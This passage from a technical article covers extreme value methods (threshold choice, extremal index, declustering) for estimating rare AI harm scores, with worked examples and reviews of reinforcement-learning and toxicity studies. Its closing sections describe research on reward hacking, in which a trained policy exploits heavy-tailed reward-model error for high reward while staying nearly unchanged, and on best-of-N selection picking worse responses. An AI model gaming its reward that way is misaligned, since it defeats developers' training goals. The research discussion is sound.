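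Matching ordinary moments is simpler still. If A is the mean of the excesses and S² is their variance, the estimate of ξ is ½(1 − A²/S²). The estimate is always below 0.5, however heavy the tail, so the method is a poor choice when the tail may be very heavy.

The Hill estimator is the average of ln(x/u) over the exceedances, where u is the largest score that is not among them. For a pure power law, its standard error is ξ/√k, or 0.02 in the example, compared with 0.12 for maximum likelihood. This apparent precision comes from assuming that ξ is positive and that the score has a natural zero. In the invented distribution where P(score > x) = 10^(−x), the true ξ is 0, but the Hill estimate above the 95 percent quantile averages 0.26. Adding 10 to every score lowers that average to 0.04, so the estimator is unsuitable for a harm score with an arbitrary zero.

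A Bayesian prior can stabilise the fit by giving less weight to extreme values of the shape parameter ξ. Hydrologists have used one that confines ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, a normal prior for ξ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 would reduce the estimate of ξ from 0.20 to about 0.15, and the quantile from 12.3 units to between 10 and 11. Hydrologists can base their priors on long records from many rivers, but a prior for AI failures is harder to justify because no comparable record exists.

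### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the exceedances include ordinary scores that may not follow a GPD, which biases the fit, and if it is too high, too few exceedances remain to estimate ξ precisely. In the example, raising u to the 99 percent quantile would leave 20 exceedances and increase the standard error of ξ from 0.12 to about 0.27. Lowering it to the 80 percent quantile would reduce the standard error to 0.06, but most of the exceedances would be fairly ordinary scores.

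Two plots can help. Both use the fact that if the excesses over u follow a GPD with parameters σ and ξ, the excesses over any higher threshold v follow a GPD with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). Their mean is therefore

mean excess over v = (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ).

This is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), or 0.25 in the example. On a mean-excess plot, the analyst chooses the lowest threshold above which the line looks straight. A stability plot shows the estimate of ξ and its interval at each threshold, and the analyst chooses the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at higher thresholds.

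Both plots are hard to read. The fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so an accidental trend can look like a stable pattern. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) gives the example of 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in England. The estimated ξ is about 0.5 at low thresholds, which means a very heavy tail, and about −0.5 at high ones, which means the tail has an upper limit.

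One automated method resamples the exceedances of each candidate threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to each resample, and measures the average distance between the resample's quantiles and those of the fitted GPD. It selects the threshold with the smallest average distance. High thresholds with few exceedances do badly on this measure because their resamples vary so much.

They also measured how much the choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. For 2,000 draws from a bell curve, they computed nominal 95 percent intervals in two ways, first treating the selected threshold as known in advance, then repeating the selection on resampled data before each fit.

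| Target, from 2,000 bell-curve draws | Coverage with threshold treated as known | Coverage with threshold selection repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Q(2,000) | 75% | 87% |
| Q(20,000) | 62% | 81% |
| Q(200,000) | 51% | 76% |

For the bell curve, repeating the selection made the intervals 50 to 67 percent wider, but they still missed the true value too often. For a simulated distribution whose tail was exactly a GPD above some point, repeating the selection raised coverage from about 80 percent to 95 percent. The remaining shortfall for the bell curve therefore comes mostly from the GPD approximation, and no interval based on the GPD alone accounts for that error.

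### Uses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually to maximise its average reward. Researchers have recently used POT to train policies that avoid rare, large losses. A common target is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss beyond a chosen quantile Q. Under a GPD with ξ below 1,

CVaR = u + (Q − u + σ)/(1 − ξ),

which is 16.7 units above u in the worked example.

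In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) repeatedly adjusted a policy to lower this estimate. They first tested the method on a problem with a known solution, where the losses followed a GPD with ξ of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Each step used 2,000 losses to estimate the average of the worst 0.2 percent. A plain average uses only the four largest losses, while POT also uses the milder losses above its threshold. POT approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew with ξ. The test favoured POT because the tail followed exactly the distribution that POT fits.

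Their second test was more realistic. A financial institution had sold a stock option and had to decide how much of one risk to offset with other options. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several candidate proportions and found that 0.599 was best. This large simulation gave them an independent check on the tail. POT came closer than the plain average to both the best proportion and its CVaR, especially with only 1,000 paths per training step, but neither method fully converged to the best policy.

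Their algorithm re-estimates the risk once for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) avoided this by computing all the adjustments from one differentiable formula. They trained two neural networks to hedge an option on a stock with rare upward jumps, aiming to minimise the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses. One network used the plain average and the other POT. They tested both on 100,000 new price paths and on a separate set of 3,000 paths from the 0.1 percent with the largest option payoffs.

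| Hedging loss on new paths | Plain average | POT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Extreme paths: 95% quantile | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.3 | 84.4 |

The gain on extreme paths is large and persisted when they trained on 50,000 paths instead of 400,000, but they caution that it does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached a similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 rounds of training. The two rows for the largest losses are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the ordinary paths should be as extreme as the 3,000, and about five of those should have given the plain-average network a loss above 49. The chance that none gave it a loss above 50.1 is only about 1 percent. These tests measure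 the trained policies' losses, not whether the fitted GPD predicted them correctly. The fits also used the ordinary method of moments, which cannot return a ξ of 0.5 or more.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a GPD to enforce a safety limit on simulated robots. The robots collected a cost whenever they hit a hazard, left a permitted area or moved too fast. The method applies the limit, here 25, to an estimated high quantile of a run's cost, rather than to the average cost as is usual. On eight tasks, it generally kept the average cost within the limit and earned competitive rewards. Compared with four other methods, it had the best ratio of reward to violations on seven of the tasks.

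The result supports using the GPD as a safety margin during training, but provides little evidence about its accuracy as a tail estimate. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at the mean cost, far below the levels where the theorem would justify a GPD. They used about 20 samples per fit, and even if all 20 exceeded the threshold, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.22 for an exponential tail. To get more data, they reused runs from earlier policies and multiplied each cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old one's. This correction can preserve an average, but it distorts the quantiles because it changes the costs themselves. They judged the fit by comparing the GPD with a normal distribution on the training data, where the GPD matched better, but did not check the estimated quantile against costs from new runs.

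## Correcting the tail fit when extreme values come in clusters

A GPD fitted to 1,000 exceedances from an MCMC chain is based on less information than one fitted to 1,000 independent exceedances, because a chain that reaches a high score usually stays near it for several steps. In extreme value theory, the extremal index θ measures this clustering.

### The extremal index

Let F(u) be the probability that one value is at most u. If n values are independent, the largest is at most u with probability F(u)^n. For a dependent sequence whose behaviour stays the same over time, and for large n and high u,

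P(largest of n values ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ),

where θ lies between 0 and 1. The largest of n dependent values is therefore distributed like the largest of nθ independent ones. The formal definition lets the threshold rise with n so that the expected number of exceedances approaches a constant τ. The sequence has extremal index θ if the probability of no exceedance then approaches e^(−θτ) for every τ.

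The simplest example is a sequence that repeats each independent value m times in a row. It contains only n/m separate values, so θ is 1/m. More generally, Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, cut the sequence into blocks of length r and divide the expected number of exceedances in a block by the probability that the block has any:

r × P(X > u) ÷ P(largest value in the block > u).

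This ratio is the mean number of exceedances in a block that contains at least one. Under mild conditions it approaches 1/θ, so when θ is 0.2, clusters average about five extreme values. The parameter θ is also the probability that an exceedance is the last in its cluster.

### Which estimates change

Q(n) describes a single case, and clustering doesn't change how single cases are distributed. The GPD formula for the quantile therefore stays the same, but the error bar grows. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) cites a 2003 proof by Drees that the standard tail estimators remain valid under weak dependence, though their variance can be larger.

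The worst score in a dependent run does depend on θ. Take the invented distribution with P(score > x) = 10^(−x), a failure line at 8, and a hundred million cases:

| | Independent cases | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q(100 million) | 8 | 8 |
| Median of the worst score | 8.16 | 7.46 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 18% |

Clustering makes a run with no failures more likely, but a run with at least one failure has more than five on average. This helps a developer who fears even a single failure, but hurts one who can handle isolated failures but not several at once.

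In a chain over reward functions, the order of the draws comes from the sampler and has no counterpart in deployment, so the worst score in a run is not a useful target. θ matters there because it determines how long the chain takes to find the tail. The probability that N draws all stay below Q(n) is about exp(−θN/n). For the largest draw to be a 95 percent upper bound on Q(n), this must be at most 0.05, which requires

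N ≈ 3n/θ.

With θ = 0.1, bounding Q(1,000) by counting takes about 30,000 draws instead of 3,000.

### How θ differs from the effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) for a mean depends on the correlations among all the values, while θ depends only on how the most extreme values cluster. For example, if each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh normally distributed noise, the ESS for the mean is about 5 percent of the series' length, yet θ is 1, the same as for independent values.

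The theoretical θ of 1 describes a limit that the series approaches slowly. Above the 99 percent quantile, about 54 percent of exceedances are immediately followed by another, and above the 99.99 percent quantile, about 36 percent still are. An analyst who relied on the theoretical value would treat these clustered exceedances as independent, so the θ to use is the one estimated at the working threshold.

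Heavy-tailed noise leads to a different limit. A single enormous shock fades by only a tenth at each step, so it keeps the series above a high threshold for some time. If the noise follows Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom, Buriticá and colleagues' formula gives θ = 1 − 0.9^α for the absolute values. θ is then 0.34 for α = 4 and 0.27 for α = 3, while the ESS for the mean remains about 5 percent of the series length.

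Stock returns show the opposite pattern. Kiriliouk and Zhou studied 15,605 daily returns of the S&P 500 index from 1961 to 2022. In their fitted model, the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.066, which would give an ESS for the mean of about 88 percent of the series length. But large losses cluster in turbulent periods, and θ for losses is about 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.28.

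### Slowly mixing chains

Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008), in *Extremal indices, geometric ergodicity of Markov chains, and MCMC*, worked out θ for random-walk Metropolis, the accept-or-reject version of MCMC described earlier. Their results for this method concern a chain on a line, and θ depends on the tail of the distribution from which the chain samples:

| Tail of the target distribution | Extremal index of the chain |
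|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential, such as a bell curve | 1/2 |
| Exponential | between 0 and 1/2 |
| Heavier than exponential, such as a power law | 0 |

The value is 1/2 because a cluster has two draws on average. Far out in a light tail, the chain almost always rejects a move outwards, because the new point has much lower probability, and records the same point again. It always accepts a move inwards, which almost certainly takes it below the threshold. Each kind of move is proposed half the time, so the chain leaves the cluster with a probability of about 1/2 at each step.

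In a heavy tail, a point above a high threshold is typically very far above it. The chain's steps stay the same size, so it takes longer to return below the threshold as the threshold rises, and the mean cluster size grows without limit. The number of steps needed to reach a level that one draw in n should exceed therefore grows faster than n. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why MCMC output often understates the spread of a distribution. When θ is 0, the formula F(u)^(nθ) is no longer useful, but the maximum may still behave like that of independent draws from some other distribution. *Quenched phantom distribution functions* (2018) describes these substitute distributions, which exist for many dependent sequences that have no extremal index.

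They also connect θ to the speed of convergence. A chain is geometrically ergodic if its distance from the target distribution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If such a chain also meets a condition on its tail behaviour, and its θ exists, θ is above zero. They leave open whether the tail condition is necessary.

These theorems don't transfer directly to regret. Brown and Niekum's chain moves through many reward weights at once, and regret has an upper limit when the weights do. But if the region of high regret is wide compared with the chain's steps, the chain will still stay there for many steps on each visit.

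### Random walks on networks

Researchers who cannot download a whole social network often sample it by walking from one account to a random neighbour. *Distribution and Dependence of Extremes in Network Sampling Processes* (Avrachenkov, Markovich and Sreedharan, 2015) uses θ to describe how much highly connected nodes cluster in such a walk. It estimates a θ of about 0.2 for a network of Enron emails, which means clusters of about five such nodes, and 0.25 for DBLP, a database of computer science publications, which means clusters of about four.

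Their analysis also covers PageRank, a walk that follows a link with probability c and otherwise jumps to a node chosen at random. A jump from a highly connected node rarely lands near another one, so it usually ends the cluster. This gives θ ≥ 1 − c for any network. With c = 0.85, the bound is only 0.15, so clusters could average up to about 6.7 nodes. With c = 0.5, they average at most two.

Avrachenkov and colleagues propose comparing samplers by θ, because the expected time to the first exceedance is about 1/(θ × P(X > u)). The comparison is fair only if the samplers spend the same share of their time above u. Random jumps raise θ but also send the walk to ordinary nodes more often, so a sampler with a higher θ can still take longer to find an extreme node. They also give a formula in which θ rises with α for a walk that jumps with probability α/(d + α), where d is the current node's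 number of connections. That relationship can hold only at moderate thresholds, because the probability of a jump approaches zero as d grows.

They use Twitter in 2012 to illustrate the error that ignoring dependence can cause. A power-law formula for independent values predicted that the largest number of outgoing connections would be 59.5 million, but the actual maximum was 22.7 million. They attribute the difference to correlation between neighbours. A θ of about 0.34 would explain the difference, but they did not estimate θ for Twitter. Independent values with the same tail would also have a maximum this low about 5 percent of the time, so the example is weak evidence that correlation lowered the maximum.

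### Estimating θ

Suppose a chain of 400 draws exceeds its threshold at steps 12, 13, 14, 90, 91, 240, 241, 242, 243 and 400. The simplest estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances, but counting clusters requires a rule for where each one ends. Robert (2009), in *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values*, describes the two usual rules.

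The runs rule puts two exceedances in the same cluster if fewer than a chosen number of ordinary draws, called the gap, separate them. With a gap of 10, the clusters are 12–14, 90–91, 240–243 and 400, so the estimate of θ is 4/10, or 0.40. With a gap of 100, the first two clusters merge and the estimate falls to 0.30.

The blocks rule cuts the chain into equal blocks and counts each block with an exceedance as one cluster. Blocks of 100 draws give an estimate of 0.30, because the first block contains two clusters. Blocks of 80 give 0.50, because the boundary between steps 240 and 241 splits a cluster. *Sliding blocks estimator for the extremal index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) slides the block along the chain one step at a time, which makes the estimate depend less on where the boundaries fall and lowers its variance in large samples. Kiriliouk and Zhou used a sliding-blocks method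 for the S&P 500 but still had to choose a block length. They chose 500 days because the estimates were stable from that length on.

Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, avoid choosing a gap or a block length by using the times between exceedances. If we multiply each of these times by the exceedance probability, then at high thresholds the result is close to zero within a cluster, which happens with probability 1 − θ. Between clusters, which happens with probability θ, it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The overall mean is therefore 1 and the mean square is 2/θ, so

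θ = 2 × (mean)² ÷ (mean square).

For a finite sample with L gaps T₁ to T_L, Markovich and Rodionov (2020), in *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation*, give the version

θ = 2[Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² ÷ [L × Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)],

with any result above 1 replaced by 1. If no gap is longer than 2, the formula uses Tᵢ in place of both Tᵢ − 1 and Tᵢ − 2. The nine gaps in the example are 1, 1, 76, 1, 149, 1, 1, 1 and 157, which gives 2 × 379²/(9 × 51,486), or about 0.62.

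The estimate of 0.62 is well above the runs estimate because the three long gaps happen to vary less in length than exponential gaps usually would. If they had been 30, 80 and 272, with the same total, the estimate would have been 0.40. Ferro and Segers' method also uses θ to identify the gaps between clusters, which it takes to be the longest θL gaps. That gives five here, but only three gaps are longer than a single step, which also suggests that 0.62 is too high.

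Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, offer a compromise called the K-gaps estimator. It subtracts K from every gap, sets negative results to zero, and fits the same mixture of zeros and exponential times by maximum likelihood. With K = 1, the estimate in the example is 0.33.

| Method | Setting | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | gap of 10 | 0.40 |
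| Runs | gap of 100 | 0.30 |
| Blocks | 80 draws | 0.50 |
| Blocks | 100 draws | 0.30 |
| Intervals | none | 0.62 |
| K-gaps | K = 1 | 0.33 |

Ten exceedances are too few. Süveges and Davison choose the threshold and K by testing whether the model fits. Markovich and Rodionov report that an automatic version of this test works satisfactorily with at least 80 exceedances. Even with more data, an analyst should estimate θ at several thresholds, since clusters often shrink as the threshold rises.

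### Keeping the peaks or keeping everything

The standard way to handle clusters is declustering. The course notes *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* recommend identifying the clusters, keeping only the highest score in each, and fitting a GPD to these peaks. The peaks are roughly independent, so the usual error formulas apply.

Critics object that fitting only the peaks wastes data and can bias the result. In a 2007 simulation study, *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes*, Fawcett and Walshaw found that it could seriously bias estimates of both the GPD's parameters and extreme levels. Fawcett and Walshaw (2012) found that using every exceedance gave more accurate and precise estimates if the analyst estimated θ well. They applied the method to sea surges and wind speeds. Volpi (2019) also argues for using the full record in hydrology, where records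 are short.

The bias arises when θ changes with the threshold. Clusters that reach a score x occur at a rate of θ(x) × P(X > x) per draw, where θ(x) is the extremal index at that level. Among the clusters that exceed u, the share whose peak exceeds x is therefore

[θ(x)/θ(u)] × P(X > x | X > u).

The peaks follow the same distribution as all the exceedances only if θ is the same at u and x. If θ doubles between u and x because clusters get shorter, a fit to the peaks will overestimate the share of exceedances above x by a factor of two. *Modelling the distribution of the cluster maxima of exceedances of subasymptotic thresholds (2012)* still uses the peaks but corrects for this, with one term for the distribution of single exceedances and another for the dependence within a cluster.

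Declustering may also fail to remove the dependence. Kiriliouk and Zhou tried several versions on the S&P 500. Keeping one weekday's returns gave θ between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the day. They also kept the largest moves and dropped any others within a set number of days:

| Days dropped around each large move | Observations left | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,053 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2,360 | 0.37 |
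| 20 | 1,155 | 0.44 |

Even after discarding more than 90 percent of the data, the remaining extremes were far from independent. Results for the first two gaps were similar in data simulated from a standard model of changing volatility, so the failure was not unique to this index. According to the paper, declustering often works for climate data, where the dependence fades sooner.

The argument for keeping every exceedance is stronger for a one-case quantile, because the quantile concerns single draws, the full set of exceedances has the right distribution for them, and the analyst can correct the error bar separately. A block bootstrap can do this by resampling long stretches of the chain instead of single draws and refitting the GPD each time. Kiriliouk and Zhou used stretches of random length averaging 200 days. The stretches should be much longer than the longest visit to the tail, or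 the bootstrap will break up the clusters it is meant to preserve.

Peaks are the better data for estimating how many separate incidents will occur. For instance, the engineers who have to fix the fault may count the three Waymo cars at the Burlingame closure as one incident.

A quantile estimated from all the extreme values can still be a poor forecast for some periods. Kiriliouk and Zhou estimated the 99 percent quantile of daily losses from eight-year windows. In the year after each window, losses exceeded the estimate on more than four days on average, instead of the expected 2.5, and on 27 days in 2008. A quantile averaged over calm and turbulent times is too low during a crisis. This problem affects deployment data recorded over time, but not an MCMC chain, where a turbulent stretch reflects only the sampler's position.

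### An example with 20,000 draws

Suppose an analyst draws 20,000 regrets from a chain and sets u at the 95 percent quantile. This leaves 1,000 exceedances, which form about 125 clusters, so θ is about 0.125. The target is the 99.9 percent quantile, Q(1,000). On average, 20 of the draws should lie above it. If θ is the same at that level, those draws come from two or three clusters, and there is about an 8 percent chance that the chain never reached the target at all. The sample quantile is therefore unreliable.

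The GPD fit to all 1,000 excesses gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.1. With 5 percent of draws above u and a target probability of 0.1 percent, the estimate is

(1/0.1)(50^0.1 − 1) = 4.8 units above u.

If the exceedances were independent, the standard error of ξ would be 1.1/√1,000, or 0.035. Varying ξ over its 95 percent interval while holding σ fixed gives a range of 4.2 to 5.5 units for the quantile. If the analyst counts each cluster as one observation, the standard error rises to 1.1/√125, or 0.098, and the interval for ξ includes negative values. The range for the quantile is then 3.3 to 7.3 units.

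Resnick and Zeber (2013), in *Clustering of Markov chain exceedances*, give some support for counting clusters. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed chains, clusters become independent of one another at high thresholds because each belongs to a separate excursion from ordinary values. But the count still overstates the evidence if some clusters are much larger than others. Robert shows that the variance of the number of exceedances depends on the mean squared cluster size, so long visits contribute disproportionately. A better count is

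(total exceedances)² ÷ (sum of squared cluster sizes),

which equals the number of clusters only if all are the same size. It matches the design effect for unequal groups if excesses in the same cluster are perfectly correlated.

| Assumption about the 1,000 exceedances | Effective number | 95% range for ξ | Q(1,000), units above u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 4.2 to 5.5 |
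| 125 clusters of 8 | 125 | −0.09 to 0.29 | 3.3 to 7.3 |
| 125 clusters, with the same chance of ending at every step | 67 | −0.16 to 0.36 | 2.9 to 8.7 |
| 100 clusters of 2 and 25 of 32 | 38 | −0.25 to 0.45 | 2.5 to 10.6 |

The third assumption is a natural starting point for a chain that leaves the tail at random, and it nearly halves the effective number. These ranges are still rough. Holding σ fixed makes them too wide, as in the earlier example with 100 exceedances. Assuming perfect correlation also makes them too wide, because eight different excesses from one visit contain more information about the tail than one does. A block bootstrap accounts for both problems, so the table mainly shows how far off the naive interval could be.

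An analyst who declusters this chain can also make the simpler mistake of using the rate of peaks in the quantile formula. The 125 peaks are 0.625 percent of draws, and using that rate with the same σ and ξ gives 2.0 units above u instead of 4.8. One cluster per thousand draws exceeds this lower level, but each of those clusters has about eight draws above it, so about one draw in 125 exceeds it. To get the one-case quantile from the peaks, the analyst has to multiply the cluster rate by the mean cluster size, which restores the 5 percent.

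## Checks that expose a false tail estimate

Software that fits a GPD will return a value of ξ for almost any set of high scores, even scores that no GPD describes. Zhou ran a series of checks on such estimates for language models and found that three results an ordinary analysis might have published were false.

### Five gates for a claim about ξ

Zhou tested whether ξ can distinguish models with similar mean scores and similar tail averages (the mean of the worst tenth of scores). The four open models tested were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify gave each continuation a toxicity probability. A second scorer used another language model to measure how improbable the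 text was.

A pair of models had to pass five gates, in this order:

1. The 95 percent interval for the difference in means lies entirely within ±0.10, measured in log-odds.
2. The interval for the difference in tail averages lies entirely within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed and fitted distributions with extra weight on the tails, does not reject the GPD at the 5 percent level.
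5. The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points, for example from the 97 percent quantile to the 95 or 99 percent quantile.

The pair then counted as different only if the 95 percent intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. The gates for means and tail averages require positive evidence of similarity, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

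### A difference that vanished with more data

The pilot compared Qwen with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. Each version had 100 exceedances. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28, and both fits easily passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

For two independent estimates of ξ, each from k exceedances, the standard error of the difference is about (1 + ξ)√(2/k), which is √2 times that of a single estimate. In the pilot this was about 0.26, and the apparent effect was barely larger. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit in the pilot because 100 exceedances are rarely enough to rule out a GPD. On the full data, the same test rejected the fit for three of the four models.

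The same formula shows how many exceedances a comparison needs. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, an estimated difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count. For the estimate to clear that line 80 percent of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Therefore

Δ ≥ 2.8(1 + ξ)√(2/k), so k ≥ 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model, for ξ near 0 | Cases per model, if 5 percent exceed u |
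|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

With 30,000 prompts, Zhou had 1,500 exceedances per model at the 95 percent quantile, slightly fewer than the bound for a difference of 0.10. If ξ were 0.9, the bound would be about 5,700.

Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient, because Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. Two 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, and a true difference of exactly 0.10 produces an estimate below 0.10 about half the time. In simulations with known GPDs, the rule detected a difference of 0.10 in at most about 46 percent of trials at any sample size. With 1,500 exceedances, it detected a difference of 0.15 in 90 percent of trials. When there was no difference, it reported one in no more than 4 percent of trials.

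Those simulations used independent exceedances. If a chain's exceedances come in clusters of eight and each cluster counts as one observation, the requirement rises from 1,570 exceedances to about 12,600.

### Scores with a ceiling

The estimates of ξ for the four models were between 0.91 and 1.21 when fitted to the raw toxicity probabilities with the threshold at the 95 percent quantile. These values imply an extremely heavy tail, but the score cannot exceed 1. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo to the 99 percent quantile, the estimate fell from 1.21 to −1.01. About 14 percent of the scores above that threshold were over 0.9, and Zhou shows that the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ tends towards −1 when scores cluster near their upper limit. This explains the negative estimate but not the large positive ones.

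A short calculation can account for both. Suppose the log-odds of toxicity, L = ln(s/(1 − s)), have an exponential tail with scale σ. When the probability s is small, it nearly equals the odds, e^L, so s has a power-law tail with ξ = σ. Near the ceiling, 1 − s is approximately e^(−L), so ξ = −σ. If σ is about 1, the same scores can therefore give a ξ near 1 at a low threshold and near −1 at a high one.

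The choice of scale greatly affects a forecast. Suppose 5 percent of cases score above 0.01 and σ is 0.9. Extending the power law on the raw scale puts Q(10,000) at 0.01 × 500^0.9, or 2.7, which is impossible for a probability. Extending the exponential tail in log-odds and converting back gives 0.73.

Zhou converted the scores to log-odds (the logit transform) and refitted the GPD. At the 99 percent quantile, the estimates of ξ were then between −0.18 and 0.00, and the GPD passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models.

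The tail shape ξ depends on the measurement scale, so the values Zhou calls the true tail shape are true only for the scale used. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, fitted the same North Sea wave records twice, once as wave height and once as height squared, which is proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. The estimate of ξ was −0.12 for height and 0.11 for its square, and neither 95 percent interval included zero. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.7 metres from the first fit and 16.3 metres from the second. Wadsworth and colleagues make the power transformation a parameter of the model, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the scale. A simpler precaution is to fit the harm score on two reasonable scales, convert both quantiles back to the original units, and report the difference.

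A transform also cannot recover distinctions the scorer failed to make. Detoxify gave 0.9956 to a fictional murder threat and 0.9978 to a quoted quarrel among passengers. The quarrel scores 0.7 higher in log-odds, but this gap reflects the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic rather than how harmful it is.

The second scorer had no ceiling, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for every model at all three thresholds tried. The outputs this scorer rated highest included fragments of computer code and stray formatting. The tail mixed several kinds of output, and rescaling the scores would not fix that.

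### One threshold out of five

Zhou used log-odds to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95 to the 99 percent quantile. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates only at the 97 percent quantile, where their ξ estimates differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap. Anyone who reported only that threshold would have concluded that the two models' tails differ.

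The pair failed the stability gate because Qwen's estimate moved too much when the threshold changed. Zhou writes that the estimate moved by more than 0.05 in both directions, but the published estimates are 0.008 at the 97 percent quantile and −0.004 at the 99 percent quantile. Only the move to the lower threshold can have exceeded the limit, but that alone is enough to fail the gate.

Comparing six pairs at five thresholds gives 30 chances to find a difference. The 30 results overlap, but picking the most striking one is still misleading. An analyst can do this without meaning to, by moving the threshold until the fit looks good. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) treats the choice of threshold as an ordered series of tests and applies stopping rules designed to limit false discoveries. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis*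 (2026) argues that one such rule, ForwardStop, is not valid here, though simulations suggest the resulting error is small.

Zhou's own final comparison has a similar weakness. It uses the 99 percent quantile as its threshold, which Zhou chose after seeing the fits. This leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 the protocol requires. It also means the stability gate cannot test a threshold two points higher. With 300 exceedances, an ordinary test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about 0.22 or larger.

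Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar means and tail averages at that threshold. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances in the first two gates produced three comparable pairs, none of which passed, and halving them left no pair to compare. The result therefore doesn't show that the models have the same ξ. The study also covers only one dataset and contains no real case in which the protocol confirms a true difference, so only the simulations show that it can detect one.

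### The tails of reward-model errors

Tail shape matters in theory for reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then guide the training of a language model. Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true value plus error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

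The proof moves a small probability, c/t, to outputs whose reward exceeds t. This raises the average reward by about c, and the KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) ÷ P(reward > t)].

If c = 10 and the reward has a heavy tail with P(reward > t) = 1/t², the divergence is 0.09 for t = 1,000 and 0.00016 for t = 1 million, so the gain in reward comes to require almost no divergence. With an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 10.

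They then examined two reward models of the time, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the plots suggested light tails, but the one for Starling 7B on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for inputs with unusually high reward also found little. Using the best input 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those models, but samples of this size provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 10,000. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error.

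Light-tailed errors can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues' favourable results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which they doubt holds in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that even bell-curve errors can make the chosen response worse on average than a random one, if the errors vary most for bad responses.

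Gui and colleagues avoid ξ by ranking responses and comparing the true quality of the top-ranked ones with the overall average. Changing the reward scale does not affect this comparison. They use half the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. On public sets of responses to five tasks, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. The method needs responses of known quality. It was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help.

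Their theory also bounds what a finite set of responses can show. If two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, the average quality of the responses they select differs by at most Nδ times the quality range. For a flaw confined to the top 1 in 100,000 and N = 100, the difference is at most 0.1 percent of that range, so a test at N = 100 would almost certainly miss the flaw.

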